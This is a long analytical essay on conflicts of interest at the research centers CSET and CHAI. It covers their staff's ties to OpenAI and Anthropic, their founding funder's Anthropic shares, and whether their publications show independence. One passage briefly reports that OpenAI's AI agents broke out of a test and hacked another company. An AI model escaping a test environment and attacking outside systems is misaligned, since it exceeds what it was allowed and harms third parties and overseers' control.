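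The University of California requires its professors to report outside work every year and to get approval before taking an executive role in a company. Most may spend no more than 39 days of the academic year on paid outside work unless they take leave. These limits protect the university's claim on a professor's time better than they protect readers from bias, since a professor on full leave at a company can still supervise CHAI students and co-author CHAI papers.

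### CSET's alumni and advisers

CSET's staff have moved to AI companies too, sometimes after working in government. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden before leading national security policy at Anthropic. Husanjot Chahal, who wrote an opinion article with Toner for *Scientific American* in October 2021, moved more directly and was at OpenAI by August 2023, when Toner was still a director there.

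Chahal co-wrote *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how countries could reduce the risk that AI leads to accidental war. It came out of a workshop organized by OpenAI's geopolitics team and a Berkeley research group, and its other co-authors included Margarita Konaev and Andrew Lohn of CSET and two people from Anthropic. Such papers are a normal way for researchers to learn what companies are thinking. They also mean that a CSET analyst who criticizes a lab may be criticizing former colleagues and recent co-authors.

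Joel Meyer, one of six people CSET lists on its advisory board, currently heads federal civilian work in Anthropic's public sector team. He used to work on strategy at the Department of Homeland Security. His current job presumably depends on how willing federal agencies are to buy AI, and CSET gives advice on that subject. In 2024, for example, Toner and Matthew Burtell wrote about how the government buys and uses AI systems.

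Other members have interests in CSET's subjects as well:

- Michael Brown is a partner at the venture capital firm Shield Capital and a director of five technology companies. He used to run the Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology.
- Alan Estevez advises the law firm Covington and other companies on export controls, among other things. He previously led the part of the Commerce Department that sets those controls.
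- Lauren Bedula leads the national security technology practice at Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm.
- Sarah Sewall is an executive at IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

The sixth member, Michael Howard, is chief operating officer of Maryland's public pension system. CSET describes the members' careers but does not explain what the board does, whether members are paid or how long they serve. The conflicts are minor if members only meet twice a year to hear about research plans, but would matter much more if members saw drafts or helped choose topics. Anthropic's presence on the board is also more noticeable because Toner often comments on the company. CSET's list of her media appearances in 2026 includes several about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and one about its claim to be a leader in safety. Readers of those articles would have little reason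 to look up CSET's advisers.

### Arguments for and against the ties

The best argument for company ties is that outsiders know too little about frontier AI. Companies decide how to test their models and when to release them, and they keep much of what they learn private. CSET researchers worked with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on a 2023 report about how language models could spread propaganda, and OpenAI's experience with its own models presumably helped. Jack Clark, who handled policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, was in regular contact with the center as a CSET fellow.

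A board seat may provide less access than one would expect. Toner has said that she and her fellow directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors often can't publish what they do learn because it is confidential. Toner's seat may have improved her judgment about AI companies in general, but CSET's readers couldn't tell which of her opinions relied on private information.

AI companies also need outside directors, and if policy scholars refuse these roles, investors and executives will probably take them. The OpenAI Foundation still recruits people with safety and government experience. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked on AI standards under two presidents and earlier been a trustee of Anthropic's trust.

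It is less clear whether such outsiders do much good. Fortune (2026) describes a scholarly paper on "mission guardians", people whom a company empowers to protect its social purpose. The paper warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the independent directors whom Unilever agreed to install when it bought the ice cream company in 2000. It argues that guardians can hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they wanted. The events of 2023 fit that warning fairly well, since Toner and two other directors who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats, and their first successors had more conventional business backgrounds.

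A scholar can advise a company, testify about it or interview its staff without joining its board, and most of the benefits of access don't require a seat. When a CSET researcher joins a company's board, the center gains some expertise but also takes on a conflict of interest that its other staff did not choose. A full-time post at a lab is more useful to a CHAI professor, who may need a company's models and computers to do the research.

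### Safeguards

Outsiders can confirm some of the protections in these cases. OpenAI mentioned Toner's CSET job when it announced her appointment, and the OpenAI role came without shares. Matheny left Anthropic's trust. CSET names its advisory board members and their employers.

Outsiders can't check whether Toner reported the OpenAI seat in CSET's internal register, whether anyone suggested that she recuse herself from the company case study, or whether Murdick reviewed the case study with the conflict in mind. They also can't check whether Toner warned OpenAI's board before CSET published the paper. Telling her fellow directors that criticism was coming would not have compromised her independence as a scholar, though asking their permission would have.

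CSET has disclosed less about Toner's OpenAI board seat since she left it. Its September 2025 announcement of her appointment as interim head does not mention OpenAI, although she had left the board less than two years earlier. Her biography on CSET's website doesn't mention it either. Most specialists already know about the seat, but a new congressional aide might need a reminder, especially when reading Toner's comments on OpenAI or its rivals.

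In an interview about her appointment, Toner told CSET that the center has no "house view" and that its researchers can disagree even on contentious issues. This protects against the influence of one person's ties, because a colleague who thinks better of OpenAI than she does, or worse of Anthropic, can publish a different conclusion if they feel free to do so. When *Decoding Intentions* appeared, Toner was one of several senior researchers, and Murdick led the center. Toner now leads it, so researchers who disagree with her about an AI company are disagreeing with their boss.

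## The founding funder's own ties to AI companies

A center that has no staff at a frontier lab and takes no money from one can still have a conflict of interest if its main donor owns part of one. Staff who know about the donor's shares might go easy on that company or be too quick to criticize its rivals. The donor's interest could also affect which centers get money, even if the researchers don't know about the shares.

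Open Philanthropy, the founding funder of CSET and CHAI, has had ties to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Many of these ties are through Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it launched both centers.

### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, a grant that Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) lists among the couple's gifts for AI safety. By OpenAI's count, its nonprofit raised about $130 million in donations, so this grant was nearly a quarter of the total. OpenAI had no shareholders then, and the grant gave the donors no financial return, but it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who was to help oversee the organization's work on safety and governance.

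Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. If he already held that role in 2016, he was among the advisors whose opinion counted in the staff's forecast of CHAI's success.

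Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married, and she went to work for OpenAI. At the end of 2020 the Amodeis left to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board to Toner in 2021 but stayed at Open Philanthropy as co-chief executive, responsible for its AI grants, while his wife was president of Anthropic. In essays from this period he disclosed that her shares gave him a large financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

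Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The article discloses that Transformer, which covers AI policy, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

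Karnofsky's family probably has a larger financial interest than the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the seven founders' combined stock at about $99 billion in October 2026. An equal split would give Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, about $14 billion. But Moskovitz and Tuna sit on the funder's board, and Karnofsky no longer does.

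### The donors' stake

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first announced funding round, in May 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Jaan Tallinn led the round, which raised $124 million. How much Moskovitz invested is not public, but the whole round equaled less than 3 percent of Good Ventures' $4.38 billion in assets that June.

By 2025 the stake was worth much more. Fortune put it at $500 million and reported that the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told *The New York Times* the couple made the transfer to avoid profiting personally. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit now holds the shares.

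Public filings do not settle the question. The most recent return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year ending June 2024, before the transfer. A company that lists its shares in the United States must name outside shareholders who own more than 5 percent, but this stake is almost certainly far smaller. If the holder is a private foundation, it must list the investment on its tax return for the year of the transfer. Many other nonprofits don't have to list individual shares, so the stake could stay out of public view for years.

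Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September, so a $500 million stake was between 0.27 and 0.81 percent of the company. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, which would make the same percentages worth between $4.1 billion and $12.2 billion. The true figure is lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2025, and lower still if the nonprofit has sold any of its own.

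Bass (2026), a critic who posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, valued the Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion, which is plausible. His claim that the shares belong to Good Ventures and make up most of its portfolio is less certain. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets before the transfer, so if it does hold the shares, they would make up about half of its portfolio by his figure.

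Giving the shares away was a real safeguard because it removed the couple's chance of personal profit. They still have an interest in Anthropic's share price, because a higher price means more money for causes they care about. Someone who has promised to give away nearly everything may care about that as much as an ordinary investor cares about profit. The nonprofit could end this part of the conflict by selling the shares, which is easier now that Anthropic trades on a stock exchange.

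The couple have other business connections to the industry. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Asana has since built products on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2024 the only Good Ventures director besides the couple was Divesh Makan, a founder of the investment firm ICONIQ, which led a $13 billion round for Anthropic in September 2025. Selling the Anthropic shares would leave these ties in place, though they don't show that anyone at Asana or ICONIQ had a say in grants to research centers.

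### Money from the Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The seven founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company also matches its employees' gifts of stock at up to three to one. The match is costly enough that Anthropic reported the expense to prospective investors, according to *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg).

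Little of this money is certain. Anthropic called the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable in its listing documents, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The amounts also depend on the share price. In late October, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private valuation, about 30 percent less than at the offering price a few weeks later.

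Even a small part of the new Silicon Valley giving could transform the budgets of AI research centers. CSET received about $15 million a year from its founding funder, and a single early Anthropic employee might be able to give that much. Coefficient Giving wants to advise such people, and its website invites donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) calls the organization a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of two likely main vehicles for the new giving.

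This creates a conflict separate from Moskovitz's shares. An adviser that hopes to attract Anthropic's staff as clients has a reason not to recommend grants that would annoy them, even if its original donors sell all their shares. Alexander Berger played down the prospect in July, saying he did not expect Coefficient Giving to have an "overwhelmingly dominant role", though he also said it might grow a lot.

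TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different worry, that if the money for checking AI companies comes from AI shares, it will shrink when those shares fall, perhaps just after an accident that makes the checking more urgent. The argument is sound for groups that come to rely on Anthropic's founders and staff, but it has applied much less to CSET and CHAI so far. Most of Good Ventures' wealth came from Facebook, and $15 million a year is about 0.2 percent of the assets it had before the couple moved their Anthropic stake, so the founding funder could have kept both centers open if Anthropic had failed.

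### Accusations of dependence on Anthropic

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that people close to the AI safety movement had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on a funding map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about technology and the media. According to Fortune (2025), she documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

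The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a larger estimate in 2026. It put Coefficient Giving at the center of a network that had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* objects that the *New York Post* used these numbers deceptively in an article about how much "doomers" were spending. The objection has merit because, by the Bull Moose Project's own count, $611 million went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on malaria, farm animals and other causes unrelated to AI.

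The $37.8 billion figure is also odd because it exactly matches the value Transformer calculated for the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders earlier in the year, when the company was worth $380 billion. If the Bull Moose Project took its figure from Transformer, it counted money that the founders still own and have not promised to Coefficient Giving.

The accusations became more specific in September 2026. Bass claimed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders depended on Anthropic stock. He made a similar charge against the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and publishes Transformer. Three days later, the *Washington Examiner* published Crozier's (2026) investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which described organizations warning about AI's harms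 as backed by Anthropic's allies. "Ally" could mean an investor such as Moskovitz or a foundation that merely agrees with Anthropic about the risks, but only the investor gains when Anthropic's shares rise.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center accepts no gifts from frontier AI companies and currently none from their employees. If followed, these rules prevent both organizations from taking Anthropic's money, but they don't exclude grants from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

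Earlier that month, Smith had asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that Coefficient Giving compared notes with the OpenAI Foundation and worked on many of the same issues.

In October the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, went further than Bass or Crozier and alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) links the leaders of one nonprofit to the effective altruism movement through past jobs, political donations, an online forum account and a 2016 conference talk. These facts are easy to check, but they show only that people knew each other or had similar views. Showing coordination would take more, such as messages in which they agreed on a plan. If such ties were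 enough, Toner's earlier job at Open Philanthropy would make everything CSET publishes part of a campaign.

### Documented links and inferred influence

The documented links are substantial. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and a nonprofit that he and his wife chose now holds the stake. The former head of their grantmaking organization works for Anthropic and is married to its president. Any claim that these links have changed what grantees write, or which groups get grants, is an inference.

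Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A halt would hurt Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy's staff had worried about early, heavy regulation years before Anthropic existed, so the refusal could have come from an honest disagreement about policy.

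Cases where the grantee's work is visible are more useful. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder, Tallinn, is an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings. SaferAI has nonetheless issued three downgrades. The article accepts these as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly, but still objects to the arrangement because a medical institute with such ties to a drug company would have to disclose them whatever it concluded. That objection seems right, since readers can't judge each rating for themselves and need to know who might have influenced it.

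Coefficient Giving granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in November 2025. The following July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, a critic could say that a funder with Anthropic shares was paying for an investigation of Anthropic's competitor. But OpenAI chose Redwood itself, even though it had the most to lose from such a bias.

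### Testing the argument on CSET and CHAI

Most of the founding funder's grants to the two centers came before it had any known financial interest in Anthropic.

| Date | The funder's ties to AI companies | Grants to the centers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | No grant to OpenAI yet | CHAI launch, $5.6 million |
| January 2019 | Karnofsky on OpenAI's board; Daniela Amodei on its staff | CSET launch, $55 million |
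| January 2021 | Amodeis leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic | CSET, $8 million; CHAI renewal, $12 million |
| August 2021 | Moskovitz an Anthropic investor; Karnofsky married to its president | CSET, $38.9 million |
| 2025 | Karnofsky at Anthropic; couple's shares moved to a nonprofit | None published |

The August 2021 grant was 37 percent of CSET's known total from the funder. Only about 6 percent of CHAI's total came after Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, counting money for interns and the later increase to the 2021 grant. His investment therefore cannot explain why either center exists or why CHAI's grant doubled. In August 2021 Anthropic was a few months old and had no product, so CSET could have said little in its favor.

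OpenAI was a more plausible source of a conflict of interest at CSET's launch, because Karnofsky was then on OpenAI's board and his wife worked there. CSET was going to advise officials on an industry in which OpenAI was already prominent. Nothing in Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant suggests that it wanted CSET to help OpenAI, and a fear of early regulation would have benefited OpenAI no more than Google or Facebook.

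However, the grants paid for years of work after they were approved. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists payments to Georgetown of $17.9 million for CSET and another $1.2 million for its study of risky biological research. In October 2023, CSET published the paper in which Toner and two colleagues compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI. By then Anthropic had a product and competitors, and CSET's main donor owned shares in the company.

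Any money CSET might have gained by favoring Anthropic was too little and too uncertain to be a sensible basis for planning its research. Few think tank reports affect a company's value at all. If one did raise Anthropic's value by 0.1 percent, or $1.5 billion at the November 2026 valuation, the nonprofit's shares would gain between $4 million and $12 million. In the year to June 2023, CSET received about 6 percent of the money Good Ventures paid out in grants. The same share of this gain would be between $250,000 and $730,000, and CSET would receive it only if the nonprofit sold the shares and spent the proceeds on grants. The nonprofit's stake was also far smaller in 2023.

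The hope of another grant is a stronger motive than profit for going easy on Anthropic. CSET's staff could know that senior people at their funder had friends, family and money at the company, and someone who wanted a grant renewed might have softened a criticism of Anthropic, more out of tact than for profit. This pressure would be strongest in a report that compares companies by name. Most of CSET's work, on subjects such as Chinese military purchasing, gives little opportunity for it. CHAI's work gives even less, since a proof about how machines learn human preferences doesn't favor any company.

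The next CHAI grant is harder to judge. Going by its earlier schedule, the funder may have considered a renewal in mid-2025, when its ties to Anthropic were much stronger than in 2016 or 2021.

New donors might still leave either center with indirect ties to Anthropic. Google, whose charity gave CSET $2 million, is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in it, and Eric Schmidt invested in the same 2021 round as Moskovitz. But Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic too, so their interests are more mixed than Moskovitz's. At CHAI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gifts can be traced to Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic.

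Gifts from Anthropic's staff would make the tie more direct. Karnofsky has pointed out that these employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. The policy he helped revise requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a center could meet that condition and still get half its budget from Anthropic's employees. METR's rules are stricter, and CSET or CHAI could adopt similar ones before they are offered large gifts.

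### Coefficient Giving's account of its own conflicts

In an October 2025 post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", published under its old name, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that philanthropic funding for AI safety was concentrated in its hands and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The acknowledgment was about concentration, however, and more donors from Anthropic would do little to correct any blind spot about that company.

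Berger told Smith that he did not think Coefficient Giving had the same "personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The couple's decision to give up any profit from their shares supports this claim. But he was describing motives, and did not explain who steps aside when a grant could help or hurt Anthropic, whether program staff may own shares in AI companies, or whether the people who choose AI grants know how much of the budget depends on Anthropic's valuation.

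Open Philanthropy was more specific in 2017, when it named Karnofsky's housemates and fiancée on the public page for its OpenAI grant. It stopped publishing such pages for most grants a few months after Karnofsky joined Anthropic.

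## Published work and public positions compared with the funder's interests

Outsiders can't see how Coefficient Giving handles its conflicts of interest, but they can read what the centers publish and check whether any of it would have displeased a donor. Such a conclusion is evidence of independence only if, when it was published, the center had something at stake, such as a grant due for renewal, and the authors knew, or could easily have learned, that a donor held the opposite view or stood to lose from theirs.

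Both conditions matter because a publication is strong evidence of independence only if a center that defers to its donor would probably not have released it. Suppose an independent center would publish a certain conclusion half of the time. If a deferential center would publish it 40 percent of the time, the independent center is only 1.25 times as likely to publish it, and publication is weak evidence of independence. If the deferential center would publish it 5 percent of the time, the independent center is 10 times as likely to publish it, and the evidence is much stronger.

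Open Philanthropy, the founding funder, seldom endorsed specific AI policies, so its position can be hard to establish. The best substitute is *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a list that Open Philanthropy published on its website that April. Muehlhauser, who was also an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and held no shares, wrote that the opinions were his own and not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic. CSET's staff still had good reason to care about them, because he had investigated two of CSET's grants.

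| Policy | Muehlhauser's view in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters of them | In favor |
| Licensing the development of frontier models | In favor |
| Controls on chip exports | Pros and cons, but possibly needed to make other rules work |
| Subsidies for chip factories and AI research | Weakly against, after weakly favoring them a year earlier |
| A national research cloud, which would give academics computing power | Probably unhelpful |
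| Slowing AI progress immediately | Less important than being able to slow it later |

The funder's staff also changed their minds about regulation. In 2019 they worried that heavy rules could come too early. In 2023 Muehlhauser still thought that the United States generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI because so many experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. A CSET report calling for licensing would have conflicted with the staff's views in 2019 but matched Muehlhauser's in 2023, so each publication should be compared with the views the funder's staff held when it came out.

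### CSET on computing power

In *AI and Compute*, a CSET report, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's finding that the computing power used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If that trend continued, they calculated, by June 2026 training a single model would cost more than the annual GDP of the US. Even if the amount of computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that progress would have to rely more on better algorithms, and advised the government to invest in talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power.

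The exact trend broke, as Lohn and Musser predicted. But AI companies have kept building larger data centers and getting better models from them, so computing power has remained more important than the report suggested. A forecast can be partly wrong without being biased, and this one is also weak evidence about CSET's independence. Muehlhauser published his list 15 months later, and in early 2022 he probably still leaned toward government support for AI research. CSET had received a three-year grant only five months before the report, so little of its funding was at risk in the near term. The report's main claim was not unusual either. The research group Epoch AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, found slower growth, with a doubling time of six months. Its *Projecting compute trends* cited Lohn and Musser for the point that growth so far above the historical rate could not last many years.

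The report was less convenient for Anthropic. Its founders had bet on larger models, and Moskovitz had invested in the company the previous May. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who had led the OpenAI research behind some of the report's estimates, nevertheless gave Lohn and Musser comments, and they thanked him by name without mentioning Anthropic. Kaplan's help suggests that people at the company did not see the report as an attack, which makes the report weaker evidence that CSET was willing to offend them.

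CSET's later work on the subject is a better test. In April 2023, the month of Muehlhauser's list, CSET released a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, who named talent more often than computing power as important to their projects' success. In *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, the announcement for a May 25 event on this research, CSET wrote that computing power "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were." In *The Hill*, Musser (2023) urged commentators to propose policies that suit the whole AI field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models." *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reported results similar to the survey's from more than 500 responses.

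Several of Muehlhauser's ideas rely on controlling computing power. They would have the government track chips, license clusters and set rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Someone could accept CSET's survey and still want those rules, because most researchers don't train frontier models and the rules would not apply to them. But CSET told officials to expect less from this tool within weeks of its main funder's staff recommending it.

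Dewey Murdick then expressed the disagreement more pointedly in his letter for the 2023 annual report. He wrote that CSET had worked to bring evidence to debates about computing power and AI governance, which he thought "can drift toward groupthink." He also took partial credit for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories. Muehlhauser had written that year that he weakly expected such subsidies to do more harm than good.

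Of the CSET items, this letter and the research behind it are the best evidence of independence from the founding funder. The letter came out when Muehlhauser's views were public, the launch grant's term was ending, and the 2021 grant had only months left. However, Murdick did not say whose groupthink he meant, and a funder can easily ignore one phrase in an annual report. CSET also kept working on the kind of policy Muehlhauser favored, including a two-part series on how the government could limit China's access to advanced chips through cloud services.

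Open Philanthropy made no known general grant to CSET after this. The known facts fit several explanations equally well. The funder may have been punishing dissent, it may have always planned to let other donors take over, or it may have made an unpublished grant in 2024.

Another of the funder's grantees, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization founded in Oxford, took nearly the opposite position. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, its response to a White House request for comments, called computing power "a particularly promising node to govern frontier AI models." If Open Philanthropy had required all its grantees to take the same position on this subject, one of the two centers would presumably not have published its view.

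### CSET on large AI companies

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum encouraging federal agencies to adopt and support frontier models. CSET's Jack Corrigan warned in *America goes all-in on Big AI*, published in DefenseScoop on December 17, that "doubling-down on frontier models" could lock the country into a costly way of building AI and leave China to find a better one. He wrote that the largest AI companies had an interest in keeping development expensive because the cost protected them from competitors. He named Alphabet and Microsoft among the few firms able to pay for it, and recommended antitrust enforcement and research into alternatives.

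The article went against the interests of several companies that supported CSET. Google Research, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum's fund had all joined its donor list that year. CSET publicized the article on its own website and quoted it in its next annual report. Little funding was at risk, because none of these donors paid for much of CSET's work. Google's charity made a far larger gift the following year, so the criticism either did not bother Google or never reached the people who approved the gift.

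The article is ambiguous evidence of the founding funder's influence. Corrigan opposed government help for ever-larger models, and Muehlhauser was wary of such help for a different reason: he feared that it would bring dangerous AI sooner. They would have disagreed about what to do instead, because Corrigan wanted public money for other kinds of AI, which could also speed up progress. *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024), published 13 days earlier by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, similarly criticized the memorandum for betting too heavily on frontier models.

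CSET's analysts put themselves at odds with more of the industry by opposing a ban on state AI laws. Google had asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan published their op-ed, *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power*, in *The Hill* on June 19, 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban. They argued, in a passage quoted in CSET's annual report, that innovation and national security both need rules and institutions that the states were already building. By contrast, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) argues that the ban would have prevented a patchwork of conflicting laws.

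The op-ed is therefore reasonable evidence that CSET's analysts would publicly contradict Google in the year Google's charity became a major donor. It is not evidence of independence from the founding funder, because CSET was agreeing with Anthropic, a company in which the funder had a stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticized the ban in *The New York Times* two weeks earlier. The position also soon proved popular in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

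### Chip exports and business with China

CSET's work on China conflicts more directly with its corporate donors' business. Its 2024 publications included a widely read analysis of Huawei's AI chips and US export controls, and Sam Bresnick's report on American technology companies' ties to China. Bresnick testified on that subject before the Senate Judiciary Committee late that year. Apple and Nvidia were not yet on CSET's donor list, so this work is not evidence of how CSET treats them as donors, but it is a baseline for detecting any softening in later work.

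CSET has continued the work since those companies began giving. In October 2025 it held a conference based partly on its study of Chinese military purchasing, with the chairman of the House committee on China as keynote speaker. In November CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen told CNBC that China's chip industry still lagged significantly because of export controls on manufacturing equipment. Evidence that export controls work is unhelpful to a company that wants fewer of them, although Dohmen was discussing chipmaking equipment and Nvidia sells chips.

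In August 2026 Bresnick returned to the subject in a *Barron's* article, "How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands", which discussed the Trump administration's efforts to promote chip exports while addressing security concerns. CSET featured the article on its website.

Nvidia's interest is very well known, so the first condition of the test is met. The second is barely met, because CSET could easily do without a gift of less than $15,000. Almost anyone would have expected CSET to continue its work on chip exports after so small a gift. Apple's gift was larger but still small. For both companies, a change in the tone of CSET's work would be more informative than its continuation, and measuring tone would require comparing the 2024 and later reports.

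None of this work tests independence from the founding funder. Muehlhauser had mixed feelings about export controls but thought they might be necessary for other safety rules, and Anthropic has lobbied for stricter export controls. CSET's China research may have displeased Nvidia while helping Anthropic, in which CSET's original donors had invested.

### Stuart Russell's public positions

CHAI's technical papers offer few tests of this kind, so the public statements of its founder, Stuart Russell, are more revealing. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm.

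Muehlhauser's list appeared less than a month later and included versions of most of these longer-term measures. The main difference was the pause, since Muehlhauser had not made it a priority to slow AI immediately. He thought it more important to gain the ability to slow it later, during what he expected to be the most dangerous period. Russell had therefore endorsed a stronger demand than the funder's staff were publicly making.

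Holden Karnofsky came closer to Russell's position that autumn. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, a global pause backed by regulation would begin right away. He was less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might achieve. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good, but one imposed by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a high chance of repeal, would be bad. He put more effort into "responsible scaling policies", under which a company promises to stop if its models develop certain dangerous capabilities before its protections are ready.

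Karnofsky had disclosed his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the post, and one commenter asked how much it had affected his choice of company policies over a pause. Another was surprised at how quiet he and Open Philanthropy had been since the release of GPT-4. Russell had spoken sooner and more bluntly than Karnofsky. The labs were plainly unenthusiastic, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter, although Elon Musk did.

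Signing the letter calling for a pause was a mild test of Russell's independence. He had tenure, and CHAI's grant had almost three years left. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, had also funded some of his research, so he was agreeing with one donor while going further than another. A signature is also an imprecise record of someone's opinion, since many of the experts who signed did not expect a pause and some did not advocate one.

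Russell criticized OpenAI in May 2026 while testifying as an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, SecurityWeek reported. He warned of a "winner take all" struggle over AI, according to ABC News. He was the only expert Musk's side called to discuss AI technology, and his testimony did not answer the central legal question, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026).

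Expert witnesses normally charge for their time, and Russell had warned about a race to build powerful AI long before anyone paid him to do so in court. But his testimony against OpenAI served the interests of Musk, who paid for it and owns a competitor. OpenAI is also Anthropic's main rival, and nothing in the testimony would have troubled CHAI's founding funder.

His criticism of Amodei in September 2026 is much stronger evidence. Amodei had published a letter, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which compared AI development to a Formula One race. When the track is dangerous, a safety car slows the drivers without stopping the race. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an article in *The Guardian*, describes three parts to the plan:

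- Independent safety evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- Leading companies in democratic countries would adopt common standards, possibly with government regulation.
- Those countries would then try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

Sam Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all supported the letter.

Russell rejected the comparison. He argued that an aircraft maker can't put a new plane into service until it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Slowing down in the hope that safety research will catch up seemed to him like letting Boeing release a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. On a closer reading, he did see some overlap with Amodei's proposal.

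Anthropic had an obvious interest, since a company that must prove its models safe before release could lose months of sales or never get permission. CHAI also had more to lose than in 2023. Its five-year grant had ended around January, and Anthropic's founders and staff were about to become some of the richest potential donors to AI safety research. A center hoping for their money would have had good reason to praise the letter and keep its objections private.

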